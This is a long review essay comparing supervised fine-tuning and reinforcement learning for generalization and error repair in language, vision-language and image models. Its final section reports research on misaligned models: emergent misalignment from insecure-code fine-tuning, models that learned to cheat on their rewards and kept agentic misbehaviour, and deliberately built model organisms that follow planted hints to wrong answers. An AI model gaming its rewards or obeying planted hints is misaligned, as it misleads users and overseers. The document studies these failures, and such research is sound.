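Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules the same. In GeneralPoints, they trained on black suits and tested on red ones. RL raised accuracy from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. In V-IRL, they trained on New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities. The starting checkpoint completed three routes, the SFT model two and the RL model 14. RL's gain is large even for such a small test, while SFT's loss is only one route. The RL model's 78% completion rate also beat the previous best result of 44%.

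The RL model also got better at recognising the cards, while the SFT model got worse. Chu and colleagues describe this as a by-product of rewarding outcomes, but their reward for the image version subtracted 1.5 points when the model misread the cards, so RL trained recognition directly. SFT put no such emphasis on recognition, and they suspect that it neglected the few tokens that name the cards because the reasoning takes up many more. The image version also compares a successful RL run with a failed SFT run, since SFT never learned the task well. In ten more SFT runs with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen, none exceeded 30% on ordinary hands.

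RL also helped more when the model had more attempts at each hand. With equal computation, it raised accuracy under the changed rule by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. Chu and colleagues conclude that checking and revising are key to generalization. That may be right, but a hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so some of the gain could come from having more chances.

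RL still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues started RL on GeneralPoints from the base model, every run failed because the verifier could not extract an equation from the model's long, rambling answers. RL also failed after too much SFT, when it started from a V-IRL checkpoint so overfitted that it got less than 1% of steps right under the changed rule. Both failures fit Jin and colleagues' finding that RL helps only when it starts from a middle range of SFT checkpoints.

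### Whether SFT itself is to blame

The SFT examples were single correct answers, but the test let the model revise its answer after feedback. To check whether this mismatch caused the drop in accuracy, Chu and colleagues repeated SFT on sequences that included wrong attempts and the verifier's comments. Accuracy under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself, not its data. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that the training objective causes memorisation.

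The experiment cannot support such a broad conclusion, because it varied the mistakes in the examples but counted face cards as 10 in all of them. A model could therefore still reach the lowest possible loss without using the rule.

RL's advantage extends beyond card games and navigation. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found RL better than SFT for translating legal texts, and it lists similar results from other fields. On medical multiple-choice questions, for example, RL's out-of-distribution accuracy was eight points higher than SFT's. The pattern is fairly common, but researchers still disagree about how much of RL's advantage would remain with better SFT data.

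### Varied prompts and written reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues repeated the text version of GeneralPoints with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their GeneralPoints prompts stated the card values consistently, without the contradictory answer template that Chu and colleagues printed. SFT on answers alone still failed when the rules changed. Llama solved 71% of ordinary hands, but none when the face cards all counted as 5 or all as 7.

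A clever test showed what had gone wrong. The prompt announced a new rule, but the verifier went on scoring by the old one. Llama "solved" 68% of these hands, almost as many as under the ordinary rule. It was playing the old game competently and ignoring the sentence that changed it. Early in training, the models had mostly followed new instructions, and they lost this ability as SFT continued. (Qwen was a partial exception in GeneralPoints, where it kept 23% accuracy with face cards at 5.)

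Lin and colleagues blame the fixed prompt, in which the rule never changed. They therefore varied the rule across the SFT examples, for instance by counting all face cards as 8, or the jack, queen and king as 7, 8 and 9. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with written reasoning. The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent.

| Training | Ordinary rule | Face cards all 5 | J, Q, K as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
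|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL after a short warm start | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varying the rule let the model handle face cards worth 5, but not face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. The likely reason is that four cards with values from 1 to 10 can form only 715 different sets. The 10,000 training examples probably included most of the solvable ones, so a model could memorize an equation for each set and reuse it when a king counts as 5. It would have no memorized equation for a set that includes a 13, because that value never appeared in training.

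So the SFT model had two separate faults. It ignored the rule, which varied prompts corrected, and it probably lacked a general way to find equations, which written reasoning supplied. Chu and colleagues' changed test, with values of 11, 12 and 13, requires both following the rule and finding equations. Solving a "new" hand in this game is also weak evidence against memorising, because the model may have trained on the same four values in another order.

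In GeneralPoints, reasoning alone fixed most of both problems, perhaps because the model writes down each card's value before calculating. It was less effective in Sokoban. After SFT on reasoning, Qwen solved every ordinary puzzle, but only 73% when letters replaced the names of the moves and 22% when arbitrary symbols replaced them. After SFT on reasoning that used random words for the moves, it solved 97% with letters and 100% with symbols. This version also did best on a larger grid with two boxes, solving 40% of puzzles, compared with 10% for RL.

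Lin and colleagues also tried penalties that keep the model close to its starting point. Such penalties protected old facts very well in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, but they helped much less here. With a weak KL penalty, Llama's accuracy stayed at 0% when face cards counted as 5. A strong one raised it to 5% but cut accuracy under the ordinary rule to 10%. A small penalty on weight changes gave 17% under the changed rule and 56% under the ordinary one. Staying close to the original model preserves some of its tendency to follow instructions, but it also hinders learning the game.

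These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but they are weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because the reasoning examples came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks. That model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and Lin and colleagues kept the correct ones. The SFT examples therefore contained methods already found through RL.

The RL baseline was also weak in Sokoban, where Llama solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles, and Lin and colleagues report no separate RL run with varied rules. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, including those with changed rules. This raises the reported accuracy of any method that peaks early and then declines, as SFT did.

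### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

RL usually trains on far more answers than SFT does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem. For SFT, they started with one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 examples in all, from either the larger Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained model.

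They then enlarged the SFT datasets to match the number of RL rollouts. Matching only the correct rollouts took about 39,000 examples, and matching all of them took about 138,000, of which 98,641 had wrong final answers. They tested the models outside the training subject, on twelve general reasoning benchmarks that included science, planning and Chinese exam questions. The untrained model averaged 33.8 and the RL model averaged 43.8.

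| Source of the SFT answers | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% the RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the smaller datasets, the best mixture was 70% from the RL model and 30% from Qwen3-14B, and it scored 40.1. With the larger ones, it was 90% and 10%. Hou and colleagues say that this mixture generalizes better than RL, but the lead is only 0.6 points. The uncertainty from the test questions alone is about that large, and they trained each model only once. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL. Overall, SFT seems to have matched RL.

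Most of the gap between the RL and small-scale SFT averages comes from two closely related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, on which answer format may have mattered more than reasoning. After SFT on 15,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Without these two tests, the small-data averages are 44.7 for RL, 44.5 for the 70/30 mixture, 43.2 for SFT on the RL model's answers and 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's.

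When Hou and colleagues repeated smaller sets of answers until the computation matched, the models still did worse than with 138,000 different answers, so more training does not explain why the larger datasets helped. They think the larger datasets help by including rare solution methods. A language model labelled the methods in the training answers, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, which gave 138 methods in all. One answer per problem from the RL model covered 101 of them, eight answers per problem covered 132, and the rollouts from RL training covered 137. Some of this increase comes simply from counting more answers, because a method counted as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times.

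They also removed answers that used rare methods and trained again. On MMLU-Pro, the model then used rare methods in 455 answers instead of 550, and 40 of those answers were correct instead of 108. So the training data affect which methods the model uses in other subjects. But these counts don't measure overall accuracy or show how much of the improvement came from the rare methods.

The wrong answers in the largest dataset did no apparent harm. Replacing about 10,000 of them with correct ones lowered the average only from 43.7 to 43.4. Two language models reviewed samples of the wrong answers and rated the intermediate steps as mostly right in 82% and 91% of cases. Keeping wrong answers would be a poor choice for repairing a specific error, though, because they would contain that error.

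Hou and colleagues support their account with a proof about a model with a single attention layer. Each question has K correct answers, each tied to a different clue in the prompt. In the SFT data, one answer is common and the rest are rare. In the changed test, the prompt contains only one clue, so only one answer is correct. For large K, a single RL update trains the model to respond correctly to every clue. A single SFT update does this only for clues whose answers make up at least 1/ln K of the training data. When the correct answer makes up less than 1/K of that data, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

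With 100 answers, those thresholds are about 22% and 1%. At most four answers can each make up 22% of the data, so the theorem doesn't show that SFT could match RL on all 100. The RL analysis is also idealised, because the update uses the exact average reward, so RL doesn't have to find rare answers by sampling, and the model starts with no preference among the correct answers. In practice, RL often makes correct solutions less varied, as Wang, Shen and colleagues found in path-finding.

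### Repairs of specific errors

In the experiments so far, a model learned a whole task. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead started with problems that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got wrong and tried to repair those errors. They used RL to locate the faulty parts of the network and supervised training to change them.

Liu and colleagues first had another model correct the wrong answers with as few changes as possible. They then used a supervised search to find units in the network that, when switched off, made the corrected answers more likely. Each unit is one output of a feed-forward layer, the part of the network that processes each token separately. They refined this selection with RL, which changed only which units were off, not the model's weights. With the chosen units off, the model wrote four answers to each question, and the reward depended on the final answer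 and the reasoning. Finally, they switched back on any units they could without loss, then fine-tuned the weights of those still off, about 1.4% of the candidates, on the corrected answers.

The main results are accuracies on the repair sets, which include the training cases. On mixed arithmetic errors, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 75.5% for Llama and from 0% to 53.5% for Qwen. On medical questions, it rose from 0% to 81.0% for Llama and from 3.0% to 78.5% for Qwen. Three-quarters of the problems in the arithmetic sets were used for training, so a model that learned all of those and almost none of the others would score about 75%.

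Public benchmarks give a better idea of how far the repairs carried over, because Liu and colleagues kept the benchmark questions out of the repair data. The next table gives percent accuracy before and after each repair on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions).

| Model | Errors repaired | GSM8K | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 80 → 91 | n/a |
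| Qwen3-8B | Medical | 80 → 86 | 59 → 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arithmetic | 73 → 77 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical | 73 → 72 | 59 → 59 |

The arithmetic repairs carried over to new problems of the same kind. On the harder MATH-500, Qwen improved from 75% to 78%, but Llama fell from 48% to 47%. The medical repairs hardly carried over. That is unsurprising if each medical question depends on a separate fact, since correcting one fact doesn't help the model with another.

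Qwen's arithmetic also improved by six points after the medical repair, so more than half of its 11-point gain from the arithmetic repair may have had little to do with correcting arithmetic errors. Training on short, neatly formatted answers could have helped in both cases.

Liu and colleagues tested rewording on ten sets of 100 problems, five for each model. Each set contained variants of one kind of error, such as losing track of a changing quantity. They rewrote the sentences but kept the names, numbers and solutions. Then, without any fine-tuning, they switched off the units they had found with the original wording. The table shows each model's average percentage accuracy over its five sets.

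| Model | Wording | All units on | Selected units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 2 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reworded | 10 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 20 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Reworded | 29 | 75 |

Rewording the problems preserved most of the effect for Llama but removed most of it for Qwen, even though the problems were otherwise the same and included those used in the search. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search on four of the reworded sets, accuracy reached 94% to 96%. The method can evidently find suitable units for either wording, but the units it found for Qwen depended heavily on the wording used in the search.

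The choice of units matters. In four of the sets, searches that started from the same number of randomly chosen units averaged between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the full method. RL's own contribution is harder to isolate because no run removed RL alone. Without both RL and the step that restores unneeded units, GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning was four points lower for both models.

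### How much of the difference comes from the algorithm

Experiments by two groups suggest that most of the difference in generalization between SFT and RL comes from the training data. In the matched experiment by Hou and colleagues, increasing the number of answers from the RL model raised the SFT average by 5.0 points. With the larger number of answers, using the RL model's answers instead of Qwen3-14B's added 7.0 points. Once SFT had the same number of answers as RL and a suitable source, switching to RL added only 0.1. In GeneralPoints, SFT on reasoning did better than RL under every changed rule that Lin and colleagues tried, but not with five cards.

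But in both studies, the best SFT examples came from a model already trained with RL, and a large supply of answers from a bigger model was a poor substitute. RL's main advantage seems to be that it finds correct answers the model can easily learn from, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on forgetting and on filtering by difficulty. A developer without such answers can't assume that SFT will do as well.

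The loss formula may still make some difference. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* describes a variant of SFT that multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for it, which removes the extra weight SFT gives to unlikely tokens. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.68% before training, 2.48% after ordinary SFT and 8.56% after the variant. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between the two kinds of SFT is less than two problems. Because the variant gives little weight to tokens the model would rarely write, it works partly like a change of training data.

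None of these studies compared SFT and RL on the same identified error with equally varied data. Until one does, the safest course with either method is to vary the rule during training and hold back some versions for testing. In GeneralPoints, a developer could train with kings worth 8, 9 and 10, then test with kings worth 5 and 13. Testing with 5 shows whether the model applies the stated rule, while testing with 13 also requires arithmetic it was not trained on.

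## Whether repairs carry over to new images

A vision-language model may rely on its prior instead of the image and count four legs on a five-legged dog. Researchers often try to correct this error with synthetic images, because the correct number of legs is known when a program draws the animal. The repair is useful only if it also works on realistic images, where results are uneven.

### How strong the prior is

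*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg, a shoe logo with an extra stripe or a chessboard with an extra row. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered ones, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the unaltered version. Accuracy was lowest on some of the most familiar subjects, at 1.0% for three-legged birds and 2.5% for five-legged mammals. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so familiar surroundings were part of the problem.

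Models have improved since then, but the prior remained strong in tests from 2026. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where guessing among four options would score 25%. When they were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each answer was a majority vote of 25 people, which overstates how accurate one person would be.

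Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor measure of whether a model is counting. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones, giving the usual count for about 65% of images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found similar drops in somewhat older models. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones. In the counting tasks, 77.9% of all answers followed the prior. The prompts deliberately mentioned the usual fact before the question, so these figures probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Showing the models an enlarged view of the relevant part did not help with counting, and on average it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

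The newest models make far fewer mistakes on simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about images. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The five best models averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required four right answers in a row to each of four related questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, including 23% that came from miscounting. Only 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked.

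That 8% is encouraging, but it does not measure the counting prior, because the exam mixes many skills, including text riddles, and does not pair ordinary images with altered ones. GPT-6.2 and its contemporaries may still count four legs on a five-legged dog more often than their overall scores suggest.

### How much of the prior comes from pretraining

Nobody has measured what share of the prior comes from pretraining. Vo and colleagues attribute the prior to Internet data, especially text. When they wrote the subject's name on the altered image, accuracy fell by another two to six points. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped by 4.3 points. So the model may have learned from text that parrots have two wings, but seeing a parrot is enough for it to apply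 that fact.

Pictures of clocks on the web very often show 10:10, and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that time for 73% of real clock images. This habit probably comes from the frequency of 10:10 in the training data. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for errors about direction and spatial relations, where accuracy was 47 and 42 points lower, respectively, on counterfactual images than on real ones. It also notes that the frequencies in the models' training data are unavailable, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

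Pretraining is still the most likely main source, but these studies tested only finished models, not checkpoints from before SFT, so SFT may also have strengthened the prior. If the prior comes mostly from pretraining, removing faulty SFT examples won't get rid of it, and developers will have to train against it.

### Counting legs on drawn animals

Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, tried this with 8,192 simple computer-drawn animals. Half were birds with one, two or three legs, and half were quadrupeds with three, four or five. Their pose, shape, colour and background also varied. Alam trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL for one pass through the drawings, either with SFT on the correct leg count or with GRPO, which sampled five answers per drawing and rewarded exact matches. Alam then tested the models on Vo and colleagues' realistic images of animals with an extra leg.

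| Model | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 | 34.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

Repairs from both methods carried over from drawings to realistic images, and RL did not beat SFT. The test has 546 questions, with 91 animals each shown at three sizes and with two wordings of the question. The smaller model got 63 more answers right with SFT than with RL, while the two methods differed by two answers on the larger model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RL, which had only 64 updates and a learning rate one hundredth of SFT's. In the scrambled-picture experiment, GRPO needed many more steps than SFT.

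RL could work even though the model started at 0% on the altered test images, because its rewards came from the drawings. GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group are the same, so the model must sometimes have given different answers to the same drawing.

The trained models can tell at least some altered animals from ordinary ones. A score of 34.6% is close to what a model would get by picking at random from the three leg counts it had seen for each kind of animal. But random picking would also have sharply lowered accuracy on ordinary animals, which started near 100% and changed little.

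It is less certain that the models count the legs. Every altered animal in the test has exactly one extra leg, so a model could score well by detecting that something is odd and adding one to the usual number. A test with missing legs would rule this out. The results of Alzahrani and colleagues suggest it would also be harder. The training drawings already included one-legged birds and three-legged quadrupeds.

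The repair carried over poorly to other objects, with small and inconsistent gains on altered logos, flags and game boards. The models started at around 65% accuracy on unaltered versions of these objects, and training made little difference, sometimes lowering accuracy slightly.

Alam also found that presenting the task differently helped the 7B model nearly as much as training did. Turning the picture upside down and asking for the number of "ITEMs", each defined as one visible leg, raised the model's score from 0% to 20.5% without training. The 7B model could evidently count many of these legs already, and training may mostly have stopped it from skipping the count. The 3B model reached only 1.5% with the new presentation, so it gained much more from training.

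Another experiment supports this for the 7B model and, to some extent, for the 3B model. Alam shifted the original model's activity in a late layer towards that of the SFT-trained version, and the original model became better at telling two legs from three. Its weights had not changed, so it already had some of what it needed to answer correctly.

### The same image under a different rule

In a second set of experiments, Alam kept the images the same but changed the rules. The models saw finished boards from four games and had to name the winner or loser under either the standard rule or an inverse rule in which, for example, three in a row loses. Before any training, 14 models averaged 67.1% accuracy under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing "winner" and "loser" with made-up labels narrowed the gap to 2.3 points, so the familiar words,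 rather than reading the boards, caused much of the difficulty.

Whichever rule the two Qwen models were trained on, they improved on new boards under that rule but fell below their starting accuracy under the opposite rule. SFT usually raised accuracy more on the trained rule, and RL reduced it less on the opposite rule. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that read every board perfectly but kept applying the trained rule would score 0% under the opposite rule, so better board reading can lower the score.

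Training on both the standard and inverse rules avoided this. Models trained this way on tic-tac-toe and Reversi improved at two games they had not trained on, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes. RL did better under the standard rules and SFT under the inverse ones. In GeneralPoints, SFT on answers alone needed varied rules to teach the model to follow the prompt, and in these games RL needed varied rules too.

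### Reading instruments

Lin, Liu and colleagues compared SFT and RL on a task with many more possible answers. In their test, MeasureBench, models read gauges, rulers, clocks, meters and other instruments in 1,272 real images and 1,170 synthetic ones. For training, they used programs to generate 3,900 new images, 100 for each of 39 instrument designs, with random readings. The GRPO reward was 0.9 for a value within the accepted range and the right unit, and 0.1 for the right format.

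| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Synthetic images (%) | Real images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| GRPO | 35.2 | 19.7 |
| SFT on answers | 29.7 | 12.5 |
| SFT on written reasoning | 21.7 | 8.8 |

With RL, about a fifth of the improvement on synthetic images carried over to real ones. The share was about a tenth for the 3B model, which gained 23.1 points on synthetic images and 2.2 on real ones. The synthetic test images came from the same 39 designs as the training images, so they measure how well the model learned those designs, not how well it reads instruments in general.

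Here SFT made the model worse on real images, the opposite of the leg-counting result. After SFT on answers, the model got about 27 fewer of the 1,272 images right, which is a small drop. The drop after SFT on written reasoning was much clearer. GPT-5.2 wrote that reasoning after seeing both the image and the correct reading, so it could give plausible steps toward an answer it already had. This may be another case of the copied reasoning that harmed vision-language models in earlier experiments.

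RL also weakened the original 7B model's bias towards round numbers. The model had given answers such as 10 and 20 far more often than they occurred, and after RL its answers were spread more evenly, much like the true readings. The largest gains were on simple instruments, such as dials with one needle and scales with few marks. Scores on four general tests changed by less than two points, and most either fell by a fraction of a point or rose.

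### Reading unusual clocks

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) used only SFT, but their results help explain why training on images can fail to generalize. They drew ordinary clocks, clocks with distorted faces, and clocks with thin, arrow-tipped hands, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 clocks of each kind and tested it on 150 of each.

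| Clock | Average error before SFT | Average error after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Distorted face | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Thin, arrow-tipped hands | 62 minutes | 48 minutes |

Fu and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer what the model learned to other types of clock. The result is arguably worse than that, because the training data included the unusual clocks. The model improved least on the clocks where it made the largest errors.

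Most of the error on clocks with arrow-tipped hands came from GPT-4.1 mixing up the hands. It did this in 45 of the 144 cases, out of 150, that Fu and colleagues could classify, and those 45 accounted for 84% of the total error before training and 86% after. When a clock had only one hand, the model read its direction almost as well if it was arrow-tipped (an average error of 8.1 degrees) as if it was ordinary (6.5 degrees). Fu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to tell the hands apart by their thickness, which works on most clocks but not on those with arrow-tipped hands.

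After training, GPT-4.1's error on these unusual clocks was still about ten minutes, even when it identified the hands correctly. The 300 training examples alone were not enough to replace the habit, though a larger or more varied set might have done better.

### Drawing what the prompt asks for

RL can also train image generators, which often draw the wrong number of objects or put them in the wrong places. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that checks for these mistakes without a learned model, so the generator can't gain reward by exploiting the errors of a learned judge.

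Their program first generates a scene of coloured circles, squares and triangles. It lists statements that are true of the scene and turns some of them into a prompt, such as a request for three red circles to the left of two blue squares. Since the scene satisfies every statement, the prompt can't contradict itself. The image model then draws its own picture from the prompt, which need not resemble the original scene.

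To check the picture, the verifier finds regions of each allowed colour, separates them into connected objects, and classifies each object's shape from its outline. It then tests every requirement. For "left of", it calculates the average horizontal position of each group and the distance δ between them, and gives partial credit of

$$q = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ \delta/m)\bigr)$$

where m is the required separation. If m is 50 pixels and the circles are on average 20 pixels to the left of the squares, q is 0.4. The training reward is a weighted sum of these scores, multiplied by a penalty that stops the model from perfecting one easy requirement and neglecting the rest. In testing, a picture counts as correct only if it meets every requirement.

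Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version of GRPO for image models. Before training, it solved 2.8% of 10,000 test tasks. Training on 100,000 easy tasks raised this to 28.3%, and training on tasks as varied and difficult as the test raised it to 46.6%. (OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 86.9% on the same test, so the trained model was still far from the best available.)

The test tasks in the next table are all harder than any of the easy training tasks. Difficulty is a score that grows with the number of requirements and objects.

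| Difficulty | Before training (%) | Easy training tasks (%) | Training tasks matched to the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–26 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 45.6 |
| 26–31 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 38.4 |
| 31–48 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

Training on easy tasks taught the model to meet single requirements better than to meet many at once. On tasks harder than those in the easy training set, this training closed 79% of the gap between the original model and the one with matched training when scoring gave partial credit for counts, but only 55% when every count in a picture had to be right.

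The training also helped with ordinary prompts about real objects. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether a picture matches its prompt, the score rose from 0.616 to 0.729. A model trained on prompts that name real objects reached 0.688. The lead of the model trained on shapes came mainly from position and counting, which its training tasks had covered. On 160 prompts from outside the training tasks, people preferred its pictures to the original model's 71.6% of the time.

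The score for writing requested text in a picture rose from 0.476 to 0.587 even though the training tasks contained no text, so this improvement is harder to explain as transfer of a trained skill. RL may have made the model follow prompts more closely in general.

The training made images look slightly worse. Two of the ten measures outside the shape tasks fell slightly, and in one example the model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. This may be because the verifier finds objects by colour and outline, so it does not reward shading. Adding a reward based on prompts about real objects eliminated the decline on both measures.

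Li and colleagues applied RL to the pretrained model without SFT and did not train an SFT version for comparison. Their experiment is good evidence that a reward from simple shapes can improve realistic pictures, but it does not show that RL can correct an error taught by SFT or that SFT would have done worse.

### What the training data have in common

None of these studies varied one feature of the training images at a time, so any explanation of why some repairs carried over is inferred from comparing the studies.

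Resemblance between the training and test images seems to matter less than one might expect. Training on coloured shapes improved counting and position in pictures of real objects, even though the shapes look nothing like photographs. Variety in the task may matter more. Li and colleagues' prompts combined many kinds of requirement, while every drawing in Alam's leg-counting set came with the same instruction about the same body part. That could explain why training on shapes helped with real objects but training on legs hardly helped with stripes or stars. The comparison is imperfect, though, because drawing a given number of objects and counting them are different skills.

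The repairs that carried over also came from data in which relying on the prior was a poor way to earn reward. Only about a third of the drawn animals had the usual number of legs, and the instrument readings were random, so favoring round numbers gave no advantage. By contrast, a model trained on a single game rule could ignore the rule without losing reward.

Misleading cues probably need to vary as well. Even during training, GPT-4.1 could keep using thickness to identify the hands of ordinary clocks. But such variety isn't always necessary, since RL on black suits alone improved accuracy on red ones in Chu and colleagues' card game. Using real photographs from the start, as the ViCrit task does with its altered captions, avoids the gap between drawings and photographs.

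It remains unclear whether SFT or RL is the better choice. SFT carried leg counting over to realistic images at least as well as RL did, but it failed to carry over instrument reading. This may be because leg counting has only five possible answers, while instrument readings have many, which leaves more to memorise during SFT. SFT on instrument readings nearly tripled accuracy on synthetic test images but lowered it on real ones, so a developer can't rely on synthetic images alone. A few hundred real images, kept out of training, are a much safer basis for choosing the method and the checkpoint.

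## Whether repairs survive further training

Models are usually trained further after a repair. The developer may run another round of SFT, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. An error that disappeared from the tests can come back during this later training, sometimes when none of the new examples contain it.

### Why an error can disappear and return

A model that rarely produces an error in tests may still be able to produce it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured the delay between a model no longer showing an ability and losing the internal representations behind it. They trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that step.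 The model recovered French immediately if the language returned to the training data before then, but had much more trouble relearning it later.

The delay was far longer in an artificial language with a known grammar. Fine-tuning quickly stopped the model from using the rules that the new data left out, but the model could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude more steps.

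Luo and colleagues trace the slow loss to random noise in the training updates. At learning rate η, a consistent push moves a weight by a distance proportional to ηt in t steps. Random pushes partly cancel, so they move it only in proportion to η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{forget}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

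In one study, experiments at three learning rates matched the prediction that halving the learning rate doubles the time it takes to suppress a behaviour but quadruples the time it takes to lose the representations behind it. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed the loss further or prevented it. Low learning rates and penalties for moving away from the original model protect useful abilities, so they may also protect whatever produces the error. However, the study covers only SFT, and in two public coding models the pattern appeared only in some cases.

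### Three measures of a repair

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) judges a repair by how much of the unwanted behaviour it removes immediately, how much returns after more training, and how well the model keeps its other abilities. The paper calls the return of the behaviour reactivation, and tests for it by fine-tuning the repaired model on either the bad examples that taught it the behaviour or 6,000 harmless worked solutions in mathematics and code.

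A repair can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the bad examples less likely, cut the rate at which Qwen3-4B followed misleading hints from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. A repair that preserves a model's abilities may not last either. De la Fuente (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that later SFT on harmless data could erase trained-in good behaviour while leaving abilities intact.

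Even the first measure depends on the choice of test prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code, which makes models misbehave on tasks unrelated to coding, and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The resulting model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 0.1% of the time or less. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was 0.41%, or only about ten answers in 2,400, but the original GPT-4o gave none.

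RL can leave more misbehaviour in place. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat on their rewards. RL from human feedback removed the resulting misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Two deliberately faulty models

He and colleagues built two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a fault so that researchers can study it.

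The first follows planted hints. The researchers took 2,000 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and added a hint naming a wrong option to 80% of them. Some hints looked like grading code or an answer key, and others cited an authority, such as a senior researcher at MIT. In the training answers, the reasoning brings up the hint partway through and then follows it to the wrong option. After SFT on these answers, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, followed 70.3% of hints on questions that it answered correctly without them.

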